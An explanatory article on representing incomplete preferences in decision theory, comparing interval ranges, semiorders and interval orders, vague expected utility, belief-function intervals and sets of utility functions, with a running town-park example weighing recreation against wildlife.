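# Representing Preferences by Ranges, Probability Distributions or Deontic Terms Instead of Single Scores

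## What a single number says about value, and when it is missing

Decision theory is the study of how agents, such as people, firms or town councils, choose or ought to choose among options. The standard version gives each option a single number, called a point score, and recommends the option with the highest score. The scores come from the agent's preferences, and they exist only if the agent has a definite attitude to every pair of options. Many agents don't. A town choosing between a park full of sports fields and a park that is mostly marsh may know that it wants better fields and a healthier marsh, yet have no answer when asked which park it prefers. Economists, philosophers and logicians have proposed several replacements for the missing score. Judging them requires knowing what the score was supposed to represent.

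### From preferences to numbers

In this literature, a preference is a comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) starts from two relations: strict preference (A ≻ B, the agent prefers A to B) and indifference (A ~ B, the agent holds A and B equal in value). By definition, an agent who prefers A to B cannot also prefer B to A or be indifferent between them. Weak preference, A ≽ B, means that A ≻ B or A ~ B. Most theories add transitivity, which means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

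A utility function represents an agent's preferences by assigning a number to each option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the agent prefers the outcome with the higher number and is indifferent between outcomes with the same number. This determines the order of the numbers but not how far apart they are. Nineteenth-century economists largely thought that the numbers measured amounts of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had a way to measure these amounts and that economists should make do with the order. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the problem with an everyday example. If you choose tea when you could have coffee, an observer can conclude that tea has more utility for you, but not that it has twice as much. A utility function that represents only the order is called ordinal, and in such a function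 scores of 2 and 1 for tea and coffee carry the same information as scores of 500 and 1.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to get more than order out of preferences. Their device was the lottery, an option that yields given outcomes with given probabilities (say, $100 with probability 0.5, $300 with probability 0.3 and $200 otherwise). Suppose that someone likes tea best, then cocoa, then coffee. Offer her either a cup of cocoa for certain, or a lottery that yields tea with probability p and coffee with probability 1 − p. At p = 0 she takes the cocoa, and at p = 1 she takes the lottery. Now raise p from zero until she is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.6, give coffee the score 0 and tea the score 1, and cocoa has to get

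0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

Cocoa's score lies six tenths of the way from coffee's to tea's. The zero and the unit were free choices. Multiplying every score by 10 and adding 5 gives coffee, cocoa and tea scores of 5, 11 and 15, and the lottery is then worth 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11, still the same as cocoa. The step from coffee to cocoa is one and a half times the step from cocoa to tea on both scales. Squaring the original scores would keep the three drinks in the right order but would no longer represent her indifference, because cocoa would drop to 0.36 while the lottery stayed at 0.6. A utility function whose differences are meaningful in this way is called cardinal.

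Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem states when the method works. An agent's preferences among lotteries have to meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries P and Q, P ≽ Q or Q ≽ P.
- Transitivity, as above.
- Continuity: if P ≻ Q ≻ R, then some mixture of P and R is better than Q and some other mixture of P and R is worse than Q.
- Independence: P ≽ Q exactly when αP + (1 − α)R ≽ αQ + (1 − α)R, for any third lottery R and any probability α strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same thing into both sides does not change the ranking.

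All four hold if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility (the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability) is at least as high. The function is unique except for its zero and unit, so au + b, with a positive, represents the same preferences as u. Utility is a record of the agent's preferences, so tea has a high utility because she prefers it, not the other way around.

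### Completeness, and Aumann's doubt

Completeness is the assumption that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Giving each option a single real number assumes completeness, because any two real numbers are either equal or one is greater. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, points out that this rules out a fourth way two items could compare, besides better, worse and equal.

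Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked the reader to accept "for the moment" an individual whose preferences are "all-embracing and complete", in a passage that Cailloux and Destercke (2017) reproduce in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He allowed that real people break the other axioms too, but he found completeness hard to accept even as an ideal, because some of the comparisons it demands concern situations the agent will never face and others are too complex to answer honestly.

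The drinks above are adapted from Aumann's example. His drinker prefers cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefers the lottery when the odds are reversed. She will not name a break-even point between these odds, so the procedure that gave cocoa a score of 0.6 can only place it between 0.25 and 0.75. Aumann did not see why this should make her irrational, and he built a utility theory without the completeness axiom. In a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated, but that it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preference order, or under a stronger continuity assumption. The correction concerns how to represent incomplete preferences, and the doubt about completeness does not depend on it.

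An agent can often choose without complete preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences gives the example of someone who must pick one of five objects and prefers the first to each of the others. This person doesn't need to rank the other four. Incompleteness becomes a problem when the agent hasn't ranked the top options against each other.

### Four reasons for a missing number

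An agent who cannot say which of two options she prefers may be in any of four different situations. A substitute for the single score can suit one of these situations but be wrong for another.

The value may be settled but unknown. A person may have a complete ranking that they are not yet aware of, which observation, introspection or inference would reveal. Someone else may also be the one who doesn't know it. A software designer who has asked a customer three questions does not know how the customer ranks a thousand products, though the customer may. In such cases a correct number exists, so it makes sense to ask how probable each candidate is.

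Judgments may also fluctuate. Amos Tversky noted in 1969 that people who face the same choice repeatedly often switch between the options without any lasting change of taste. Cailloux and Destercke count an attraction as a preference only if it stays stable over a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes of context, so by their standard a person who wavers has no preference. They concede that one could still model her as having complete preferences plus random noise, but they doubt this because experiments have found that choices also shift systematically with the wording of the question.

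Differences too small to notice can also rule out a single score. The standard example is a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first with no sugar, the next with one grain, the next with two, and so on up to 999. No one can taste the difference between neighbours, so the drinker is indifferent between each cup and the next, but she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. A utility function would have to give neighbouring cups the same score, so all the cups would have the same score and the function could not represent that preference. Her preferences are still complete, because she has an attitude to every pair, but her indifference is not transitive.

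Finally, the comparison itself may be unsettled. Someone who can't say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda may have enough facts about both, and about herself, but no common basis for comparing the two losses. Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, traces some of these cases to a lack of experience. A graduate who is deciding about medical school may have no precise utility for life as a physician, and reflection cannot make up for experience that she has not had. On his account, a utility is imprecise when no single number accurately characterises it. The indeterminacy is in the representation by one number, not in the attitude itself, and another type of representation might fit the attitude well.

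Unsettled comparisons challenge the point score most, because the number would be missing rather than unknown, unstable or imprecise. But people dispute whether such comparisons exist. A defender of completeness can say that an agent who favors neither of two options is just indifferent between them.

### Why unranked is not the same as indifferent

The standard reply to that defender is an argument about small improvements. The philosopher Joseph Raz described a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, where neither career seems better than the other. If the two careers were equally good, a slight improvement to the legal one, such as a bit more pay, would make it better than the musical one. But to most people, the improved legal career doesn't seem better.

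In general terms, with A+ for a slightly improved version of A:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good.

The conclusion follows by transitivity. If A+ ≻ A and A ~ B, then A+ ≻ B, which the third premise denies. The same reasoning applies with "preferred" in place of "better", and the argument was originally about preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at the possibility in 1954, Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974, before Raz and Derek Parfit made it famous in the 1980s. Two options are unranked when the agent prefers neither and is not indifferent between them. Unranked options stay unranked when one is slightly improved, whereas any improvement,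 however small, would turn indifference into a preference for the improved option.

The argument is valid, but its premises can seem true even when a complete ranking exists. Suppose the coffee drinker notices a difference only when it exceeds ten grains of sugar, and cups A, B and A+ contain 512, 506 and 500 grains. She prefers A+ to A, which has twelve more grains, but cannot tell either from B. All three premises seem true to her, yet the cups can be ranked by sugar. Ignorance can produce the same pattern, since one career may be better even if nobody can see which.

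Vagueness is a harder alternative to rule out. Some philosophers, including John Broome, hold that "better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does. On this view, one of the three usual relations holds between the careers, but it is indeterminate which. The small-improvement argument works only if it is plainly false that any of the three holds. Chang grants that the argument doesn't rule out vagueness by itself and that doing so takes a separate argument. Broome has also argued that if "better than" is vague, no items are unranked, but philosophers have raised many counterexamples to the principle he relies on.

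These gaps are serious for a theory of value but matter somewhat less for a theory of preference. This person may have no preference that would settle her choice, whether or not law is in fact the better career.

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, proposed "on a par" as a fourth way two items can compare, besides "better", "worse" and "equally good". Two items are on a par when they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. "Unranked" is more neutral because it leaves open whether two options are on a par or not comparable at all.

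### The park example

Suppose that a town has one site and several plans for a park. Its planners have scored each plan on recreation and on wildlife, and nobody disputes the scores. What the town has not settled is how much the one matters against the other. Let w be the weight on recreation, so that 1 − w is the weight on wildlife. The utility of a plan is then

w × recreation + (1 − w) × wildlife.

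The town will say only that w lies between 0.3 and 0.7. A point of wildlife is worth about 2.3 points of recreation at w = 0.3, but about 0.43 at w = 0.7.

| Plan | Recreation | Wildlife | Utility | at w = 0.3 | at w = 0.5 | at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 2 + 6w | 3.8 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 8 − 6w | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| C | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| A+ | 8.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 + 6w | 4.3 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
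| B+ | 2.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 − 6w | 6.7 | 5.5 | 4.3 |

Plan A is mostly sports fields, B is mostly marsh, and C is a compromise. A scores 2 + 6w and B scores 8 − 6w, so A scores higher when the weight w is above 0.5 and B scores higher when it is below. The town allows weights both above and below 0.5, so between A and B it prefers neither plan to the other.

The town is not indifferent between A and B either. A+ is plan A with half a point more of each good, and its utility exceeds that of A by exactly 0.5 whatever w is, so the town prefers A+ to A without having to settle on a weight. But A+ beats B only when w is above about 0.46. At w = 0.3, it loses by 4.3 to 6.2. The example therefore meets the three premises of the small-improvement argument, so A and B are unranked. If the town had committed to w = 0.5, both plans would have scored 5 and it would have been indifferent between them, so the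 extra half point would have made it prefer A+ to B. By symmetry, B+ beats B at every weight and is unranked with A.

The compromise, C, beats A when w is below about 0.47 and beats B when w is above about 0.53, so it is unranked with each of them. But no weight puts C first among the three, because the better of A and B always scores at least 5.

Only w is uncertain in the example, and each of the four reasons for a missing number explains that uncertainty differently. The town may have a true weight that a survey would reveal. Its council may favor 0.4 in one meeting and 0.6 in the next. It may be unable to tell 0.5 from 0.51. Or there may be no fact about how much marsh a football pitch is worth, beyond the limits the town has already given.

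One can then record the town's attitude in several ways. A range replaces each plan's single score with an interval, which is 3.8 to 6.2 for both A and B. A set of utility functions keeps every weight from 0.3 to 0.7, with each weight giving one function that scores all the plans. A distribution over utilities adds probabilities to those functions, so one can ask how likely A is to be the better plan. Deontic terms replace the score with a verdict that the plan is obligatory, permissible or forbidden.

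## Ranges: an interval of values for each option

The smallest change to a point score is to replace the number with a range, an interval with a lower and an upper bound. One option beats another when its whole range lies above the other's:

a ≻ b exactly when lower(a) > upper(b).

If two options' ranges overlap, neither option beats the other. Öztürk, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2010), in *Representing preferences using intervals*, consider three objects whose values someone knows only roughly: a is worth between 10 and 12, b between 11 and 14, and c between 13 and 15. Object c beats a because c's lowest value, 13, is more than a's highest, 12. Object b's range overlaps with both of the others, so b neither beats nor loses to either. A point score is a range whose two bounds are equal.

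An overlap is open to two readings. Öztürk and colleagues count it as indifference, which keeps preferences complete. One can also take the two options to be unranked. Both readings yield the same strict preferences, so the ranges alone don't separate someone who notices no difference from someone who has no common basis for comparison. Choosing between options whose ranges overlap takes a further rule, and the candidates are the same as for sets of utility functions. (The philosopher Joshua Gert also uses ranges, but his measure how strongly an agent may prefer an option.)

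### Ranges of equal width

The oldest reason for using ranges in preference theory is the row of coffee cups with indistinguishable neighbours. Jamison and Lau (1973), in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, observe that the usual economic assumptions imply a nearly perfect power to discriminate between options. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, gave up that assumption and allowed indifference to be intransitive. In the standard numerical version, each option has a score u, and there is one threshold t for all comparisons:

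a ≻ b exactly when u(a) > u(b) + t.

This is the range rule with every range t wide and centred on the option's score. Luce called this kind of preference order a semiorder.

Ranges can represent the drinker with the ten-grain threshold, who prefers less sugar. Each cup's score is the number of grains by which it falls short of 600, and its range runs five points either side of that score. The cups with 500, 506 and 512 grains then get ranges of 95 to 105, 89 to 99 and 83 to 93. The drinker prefers the 500-grain cup to the 512-grain cup, and the ranges reflect this because 95 is more than 93. The drinker has no preference between the 506-grain cup and either of the others, and its range overlaps with both of theirs.

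Equal widths are too restrictive for the park example, though. If the town improves plan A twice, first to A+ and then to A++, it prefers A++ to A+ and A+ to A whatever the weight w. With 9 points for recreation and 3 for wildlife, A++ has utility 3 + 6w. It is still unranked with B, because its utility is lower than B's at w = 0.3 (4.8 against 6.2) and higher at w = 0.7 (7.2 against 3.8). A semiorder can't represent these preferences, because the two steps of preference would put A++ more than 2t above A, while B would have to lie within t of both, leaving A and A++ at most 2t apart.

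### Unequal widths and Fishburn's condition

The difficulty disappears if some ranges are wider than others. Suppose A has the range 1 to 2, A+ has 3 to 4, A++ has 5 to 6, and B has 0 to 7. The three versions of A are then in the right order, and B overlaps with all of them. These numbers only have to reproduce the town's preferences, just as an ordinal utility function only has to get the order right. They aren't the lowest and highest utilities that the town's weights produce.

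A preference order that ranges of any width can represent is an interval order. Norbert Wiener analysed such orders before Luce's paper, and the economist and mathematician Peter Fishburn later characterised them with a single condition:

If a ≻ b and c ≻ d, then a ≻ d or c ≻ b.

The proof that ranges force this condition is short. Suppose that a beats b and c beats d, but a does not beat d. Then:

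1. lower(c) > upper(d), because c beats d.
2. upper(d) ≥ lower(a), because a does not beat d.
3. lower(a) > upper(b), because a beats b.

Together these give lower(c) > upper(b), so c beats b. The argument holds regardless of how anyone chose the ranges or how wide they are.

Fishburn also proved the converse, in a theorem that Manzini and Mariotti (2004), in *How vague can one be?*, restate. If there are countably many options (so that one could list them), no option is preferred to itself, and the condition holds, then there are a function u and a positive function σ such that

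a ≻ b exactly when u(a) > u(b) + σ(b).

Here the range of b runs from u(b) to u(b) + σ(b), so σ(b) is its width. The condition also makes preference transitive. If a ≻ b and b ≻ d, it requires a ≻ d or b ≻ b. Nobody prefers an option to itself, so a ≻ d must hold.

### Improvements on both sides

In the park example, A's utility ranges from 3.8 to 6.2 and A+'s from 4.3 to 6.7. These ranges overlap, so A+ does not beat A under the range rule, even though its utility is half a point higher at every weight.

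Rules that tolerate some overlap between ranges cannot help the town either. Öztürk and colleagues discuss one that adds a point inside each range and ranks a above b if the lower bound of a falls between the point added to b and the upper bound of b. But plans A and B have the same range and the same midpoint, so any rule that uses only the ranges must treat A+ against A exactly as it treats A+ against B. The town prefers A+ to A but has no preference between A+ and B.

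The remaining option is to choose other ranges that fit the preferences better, which works when only one side is improved. The ranges 1 to 2 for A, 3 to 4 for A+ and 0 to 5 for both B and C reproduce all the town's preferences among these four plans, because A+ beats A and every other pair overlaps. But these ranges make B look much vaguer than A, though the original example treats the two plans symmetrically.

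Ranges cannot represent the town's preferences when both options have improved versions. The town prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, so Fishburn's condition would require it to prefer A+ to B or B+ to A. But the town does not rank A+ against B or B+ against A.

This limitation is serious because the pattern is so common. If a little more pay does not make the legal career better than the musical one, it seems just as plausible that a small improvement to the musical career would not make it better than the legal one. Ranges can represent either judgment alone, but no assignment of ranges can represent the preferences of someone who accepts both.

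### The loss of correlation

The ranges for A and A+ are misleading because they don't show that both values depend on the same weight w. When A+ is at its lowest, 4.3, A is also at its lowest, 3.8. Comparing the lower bound of A+ with the upper bound of A means comparing one plan at w = 0.3 with the other at w = 0.7, but the town has only one weight at a time.

Interval arithmetic, the standard way of calculating with ranges, makes the loss visible. To subtract one range from another, take the smallest and the largest difference between their members:

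[4.3, 6.7] − [3.8, 6.2] = [4.3 − 6.2, 6.7 − 3.8] = [−1.9, 2.9].

The true difference between A+ and A is exactly 0.5. Even A minus itself comes out as −2.4 to 2.4.

Lotteries suffer in the same way. Suppose that the town tosses a fair coin, building A on heads and B on tails. Interval arithmetic averages the lower bounds and the upper bounds, so the coin toss gets half of 3.8 to 6.2 plus half of 3.8 to 6.2, which is 3.8 to 6.2 again. But at any given weight the expected utility is

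½(2 + 6w) + ½(8 − 6w) = 5.

A higher weight w raises the value of recreation and lowers the value of wildlife by the same amount, so the toss is worth exactly 5 whatever w is.

The error prevents the town from ranking the coin toss above the compromise plan C. The toss is better at every weight, because it is always worth 5 and C is always worth 4.8. But if the toss is given a range of 3.8 to 6.2, the ranges no longer show that it is better, because 4.8 lies inside that range. The town could work out the value of the toss separately for each weight and record the result as 5, but it would then be calculating with utility functions, and the range of the toss would no longer follow from the ranges of A and B.

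### Expected utility with ranges

Several economists have nevertheless tried to build a theory of lotteries on ranges. In *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives*, Manzini and Mariotti (2008) generalise expected utility to allow incomplete preferences, replacing utility numbers with intervals. They call the result a linear interval order. If both bounds are linear in the probabilities, a lottery's lower bound is the expected value of its outcomes' lower bounds, and likewise for the upper bound. When every range is a single point, this is ordinary expected utility.

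To get such a representation, Manzini and Mariotti need several "sure-thing" axioms, which carry judgments about options over to combinations of those options. Their earlier paper, *How vague can one be?*, has a simple version of the idea. It uses open decisions in place of lotteries: a ⊕ c is the situation in which the agent has kept both a and c available. There are two principles:

- Preference: if a ≻ b and c ≻ d, then a ⊕ c ≻ b ⊕ d.
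- Vagueness: if there is no preference between a and b, and none between c and d, then there is none between a ⊕ c and b ⊕ d.

The Vagueness Sure Thing axiom of the 2008 theory is presumably the second principle with lotteries in place of open decisions. If so, any theory with linear ranges must satisfy it. When the ranges of a and b overlap, lower(a) ≤ upper(b), and when those of c and d overlap, lower(c) ≤ upper(d). Averaging the two inequalities shows that a coin toss between a and c cannot beat a coin toss between b and d, and the same argument shows that the second toss cannot beat the first.

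The two principles together imply Fishburn's condition. Suppose that a ≻ b and c ≻ d, but that the agent has no preference between a and d or between c and b. The preference principle implies that a ⊕ c ≻ b ⊕ d, while the vagueness principle implies that there is no preference between a ⊕ c and d ⊕ b. This is a contradiction, because b ⊕ d and d ⊕ b are the same open decision. (The cases in which the agent prefers d to a, or b to c, take a little more work.) The town in the park example has this pattern of preferences, so it must reject one of the principles. A coin toss between A+ and B+ counts against the vagueness principle. Lederman (2023) studies a related conflict between a dominance principle and Independence.

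Manzini and Mariotti find the vagueness principle less compelling than the preference principle, and they derive it from other assumptions. The main one is that an agent cannot compare two options if and only if she would rather postpone the choice than take either. They consider this compelling if preferences are what choices reveal, since someone who keeps both options open has shown that she cannot decide. They allow exceptions if preferences are feelings. For example, a man on a first date may be unable to decide between a cheap bar and an expensive restaurant, yet prefer committing to either over worrying about the choice throughout the film.

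If one keeps only the preference principle, a weaker representation is available:

a ≻ b exactly when u(a) > u(b) + σ(a, b).

The vagueness term now depends on the pair, so the options no longer have ranges of their own. This model can fit all the preferences in the park example. The utilities are those at w = 0.5, which are 5 for A and B, 5.5 for A+ and B+, and 4.8 for C, and σ is 0 for the pairs (A+, A) and (B+, B) and 1 for every other pair. But σ is then little more than a list of which pairs the town can compare. Manzini and Mariotti prove that two values of σ are always enough for finitely many options, and they suggest reading them as "confused" and "not confused".

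Linear ranges also conflict with Independence, von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition that mixing the same thing into two options leaves their ranking unchanged. The ranges that fitted the one-sided improvement were 1 to 2 for A, 3 to 4 for A+ and 0 to 5 for B. With these, a coin toss between A+ and B gets 1.5 to 4.5, and one between A and B gets 0.5 to 3.5. These ranges overlap, so the town has no preference between the tosses, although the one with A+ is better by a quarter of a point at every weight.

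Other ranges would not help. For the toss with A+ to win, the gap between upper(A) and lower(A+) must be greater than the width of B's range. But B's range overlaps with those of both A and A+, so it must be at least as wide as that gap. Ranges therefore cannot fit even the one-sided improvement once the town compares coin tosses and follows Independence, although they can when the only options are plans.

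Manzini and Mariotti (2004), in *A Theory of Vague Expected Utility*, turn a failure of Independence to descriptive use. They consider simple gambles that pay a prize x with probability p and nothing otherwise, and they keep the threshold σ constant:

(x, p) ≻ (y, q) exactly when p × u(x) > q × u(y) + σ.

Cutting both probabilities by the same factor shrinks the gap in expected utility but not the threshold, so a clear preference can disappear. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that most people choose a certain prize of 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000, but a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first with all probabilities divided by four, so this switch violates expected utility theory. With u(x) = ln(x + 1), the expected utility of the certain prize is about 1.37 higher than that of the alternative, while the gap in the second pair is only about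 0.34. A threshold between these two figures produces a preference in the first pair and none in the second, where people can then use a rule of thumb such as "take the bigger prize".

*On the hierarchical nature of partial preferences over lotteries* (Sauro, 2017) finds that some axiom systems that are equivalent for complete preferences are not equivalent for incomplete ones, and that some are more restrictive than others. Expected utility can therefore be extended to incomplete preferences in more than one way, and the choice of axioms matters more than it does for complete preferences.

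### Ranges from imprecise beliefs

Ranges can also arise when the agent's preferences among outcomes are complete and only her beliefs are imprecise. *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (Denœux and Shenoy, 2019) covers this case. Unlike an ordinary probability distribution, a belief function can put weight on a set of outcomes without dividing that weight among the members.

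Their main illustration is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Red gets a weight of 1/3, and the set {black, yellow} gets 2/3. A $100 bet on black therefore gives a weight of 1/3 to winning nothing and 2/3 to the set {$100, $0}.

The agent next has to value that set. Let $100 have utility 1 and $0 utility 0, and offer her lotteries with a known chance p of winning. Suppose that she prefers the unspecified prize when p is 0.2 or less, prefers the lottery when p is 0.3 or more, and cannot name a point of indifference in between. The set then gets the range 0.2 to 0.3. Denœux and Shenoy's theorem says that the range of any bet is the weighted sum of the ranges of its sets:

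| Bet of $100 on | Calculation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 × 1 | 0.33 |
| Black | 2/3 × [0.2, 0.3] | 0.13 to 0.20 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × [0.2, 0.3] | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 × 1 | 0.67 |

She prefers red to black, and black or yellow to red or yellow. Ellsberg reported that this pattern is frequent. No single probability for black explains it, because the first preference requires a probability below 1/3 and the second requires one above 1/3.

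Denœux and Shenoy call it "arguably too strict" to rank two options only when their ranges are completely separate. In their theory, an agent weakly prefers one option to another when the first option's lower and upper bounds are each at least as high as the second's. The agent leaves two options unranked only when one range lies strictly inside the other.

Little direct evidence exists for or against such unranked pairs. Denœux and Shenoy discuss informal experiments with an urn of n balls, exactly one of them red and the rest of unknown colours. All the respondents bet on red when n was 7 or less, and several switched to another colour when n was 8 or more. The model predicts that the two bets are unranked when n is near the switching point, but the respondents had no way to report that they couldn't choose.

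The theory is also demanding to apply because every set of outcomes needs its own range, which means up to 55 numbers for five outcomes. Denœux and Shenoy reduce the number by also assuming that only the best and worst members of a set matter. An agent must then be indifferent between an unspecified prize from {$0, $1, $1,000} and one from {$0, $999, $1,000}. They admit that this looks counterintuitive but argue that it is unavoidable for an agent who is completely ignorant about which outcome will occur.

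The theory doesn't cover the park example, because it requires complete preferences among single outcomes, and the town cannot rank A and B. Applying only its comparison rule to the plans' lowest and highest utilities would correctly rank A+ above A, but would wrongly rank A+ above B. It would also wrongly imply that the town is indifferent between A and B, since their ranges are identical.

The rule does work if each plan's lower bound is its utility at w = 0.3 and its upper bound is 10 more than its utility at w = 0.7. The ranges are then 3.8 to 16.2 for A, 4.3 to 16.7 for A+, 6.2 to 13.8 for B, and 6.7 to 14.3 for B+. A+ beats A, B+ beats B, and every other pair is unranked because one range contains the other. But 3.8 to 16.2 is not a range of values that plan A might have. Its bounds come from two different utility functions, and the 10 is added only to keep the upper bound above the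 lower one.

### More than one range per option

*Beyond Scalars* (Moosavi Ramezanzadeh and Beresteanu, 2025) also extends ranges, giving each option one range per criterion. An option must come out ahead on every criterion to be preferred. With two criteria, such as recreation and wildlife, an option's ranges form a rectangle. With more criteria, or with axes that are not at right angles, they form a zonotope, the shape formed by adding line segments together. A preference order's interval dimension is the smallest number of criteria that can represent it.

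One range per plan cannot represent the preferences in the park example, as Fishburn's condition shows, but two can. Let the criteria be "utility at w = 0.3" and "utility at w = 0.7". A+ scores higher than A on both, while A+ and B each score higher on one. Each of these ranges is a single value, so the example needs several criteria but no range wider than that. A zonotope becomes useful when the scores within a criterion are also imprecise, for instance if the planners knew a marsh's wildlife score only to within one point.

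The paper is an incomplete draft, and one of its definitions needs correcting. Under that definition, x is at least as good as y on a criterion when the lower bound of x is no less than the upper bound of y. Every option should be at least as good as itself, but the definition allows this only when the option's range is a single point. Reading the comparison as strict preference removes the problem. The shapes also don't capture correlation between the options' scores on the same criterion. If a faulty survey method inflated the wildlife scores of all the plans equally, their wildlife ranges might overlap even though the order of the plans was certain.

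### When ranges are enough

The range rule is exactly right when any value in one option's range could occur together with any value in the other's. Option a is then better than option b in every possible combination if and only if a's lowest value exceeds b's highest.

Measurement error often has this form. Suppose two teams survey two different marshes with separate instruments, and report 40 to 50 species for one and 55 to 70 for the other. The errors in the two surveys are independent, and the second marsh has more species whatever the errors were. If the second range had been 45 to 70, the ranges would have overlapped, correctly showing that either marsh could have more species. The same holds for values that are imprecise for unrelated reasons, such as the price of a house and the salary in a job offer from another city.

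Even when different options are independent of each other, an option is not independent of a slightly improved version of itself, so comparing their ranges can mislead. If the first marsh gains two species that it certainly did not have before, its range moves from 40–50 to 42–52. The old and new ranges overlap, but the marsh is certainly richer, because both counts contain the same survey error.

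Ranges suit unnoticed differences for another reason. In the coffee example, the width of a range describes how finely the drinker can taste, not doubt about the cup. A cup with two grains less sugar is no better to her than the original, so their ranges should overlap. The town's case is different because it can see that A+ is better than A.

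## Sets of utility functions and the rules for choosing with them

A set of utility functions keeps the link between options that ranges lose. Every function in the set scores every option, and in the park example there is one function for each weight w from 0.3 to 0.7. The set ranks options by unanimity:

a ≻ b exactly when u(a) > u(b) for every function u in the set.

The agent is indifferent between a and b when every function scores them equally, and does not rank them when the functions disagree. These rules reproduce all the town's preferences among A, A+, B and B+, which no assignment of ranges can do.

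If the council had just two members, one with w = 0.3 and the other with w = 0.7, and ranked plans only when both agreed, its preferences would be the same as those of the whole set. A plan's score at any weight in between is a weighted average of its scores at 0.3 and 0.7, so a plan that scores higher than another at both ends also scores higher everywhere between them.

### What a range leaves out

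A set of utility functions determines each option's range, from its lowest score to its highest, but the ranges don't determine the set. On a graph with plan A's score on one axis and plan B's on the other, the set gives a line segment from (3.8, 6.2) to (6.2, 3.8), because the two scores add up to 10 at every weight. The ranges give the whole square around that segment, including the corners where both plans score 6.2 or both score 3.8, which no weight produces.

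Replacing a set of utility functions with a range for each option discards the information about which scores come from the same function. Whenever the range rule ranks one option above another, every function in the set does too. The converse is false, because every function ranks A+ above A but the range rule does not.

### Expected utility without completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern already suspected that something like this was possible. They wrote that without completeness one could still have a theory, with a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they found the idea less satisfactory and did not pursue it. Aumann later noted that nobody had published the details. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, supplied them. An earlier version of the paper had circulated under a pen name, as Manolo (2002), in *Expected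 Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. Their theorem has three axioms:

- Preorder: every lottery is weakly preferred to itself, and weak preference is transitive.
- Independence: as before, mixing the same third lottery into both sides does not change the ranking.
- Continuity: if two sequences of lotteries converge, and each lottery in one is weakly preferred to its counterpart in the other, then the same holds for the limits.

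The outcomes must form a compact metric space, which covers any finite list of outcomes and also all amounts of money between two limits. The axioms then hold if and only if there is a closed and convex set U of continuous utility functions such that

p ≽ q exactly when the expected utility of p is at least that of q for every u in U.

The assumptions are those of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but without completeness and with a slightly stronger form of continuity. Manolo did not know whether a weaker form of continuity would be enough, except when the number of outcomes is finite.

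The idea of the proof is geometric, and *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) states it particularly clearly. Because of Independence, a preference between two lotteries depends only on the difference between them. If moving a 10% chance from coffee to tea is an improvement, it is an improvement whatever the rest of the lottery contains. Adding two favourable changes, or enlarging one, gives another favourable change, so the set of all favourable changes is a convex cone. Each utility function corresponds to a flat boundary with the whole cone on one side, and a closed convex cone is exactly the region that lies on that side of every such boundary. If preferences are complete, the cone fills half the space, so it has only one such boundary and one utility function is enough.

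Some sets are very large. If someone prefers more money to less but has no settled attitude to risk, the set contains every increasing utility function. She prefers a coin toss for $10 or $20 to a coin toss for $5 or $20, because the first has higher expected utility under every function in the set. But she can't rank the first toss against $14 for certain. The $14 has higher expected utility if the function is risk-averse enough, while the toss, which is worth $15 on average, has higher expected utility if utility equals the number of dollars. Economists call this ordering first-order stochastic dominance, and it is a standard example of an incomplete preference that satisfies the axioms.

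A single expected utility function is unique except for its zero and unit, but a set of functions is less tightly determined. The preferences stay the same if we rescale any function in the set, add a constant to it, or expand the set to include mixtures and limits of its functions. Two sets represent the same preferences exactly when these operations can turn both into the same set. For example, the two council members' utility functions represent the same preferences as the set given by the full range of weights on them. The preferences therefore don't fix a zero or a unit that the functions share, which matters a great deal for some of the choice rules below.

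Aumann had a more modest aim. He wanted one function that respects all the agent's preferences, even if it does not show where she has none. In the park example, the function with w = 0.5 does this. It ranks A+ above A and B+ above B, and the town never prefers another plan to the one with the highest score. But it also gives A and B the same score, so anyone who sees only this function would conclude that the town is indifferent between them.

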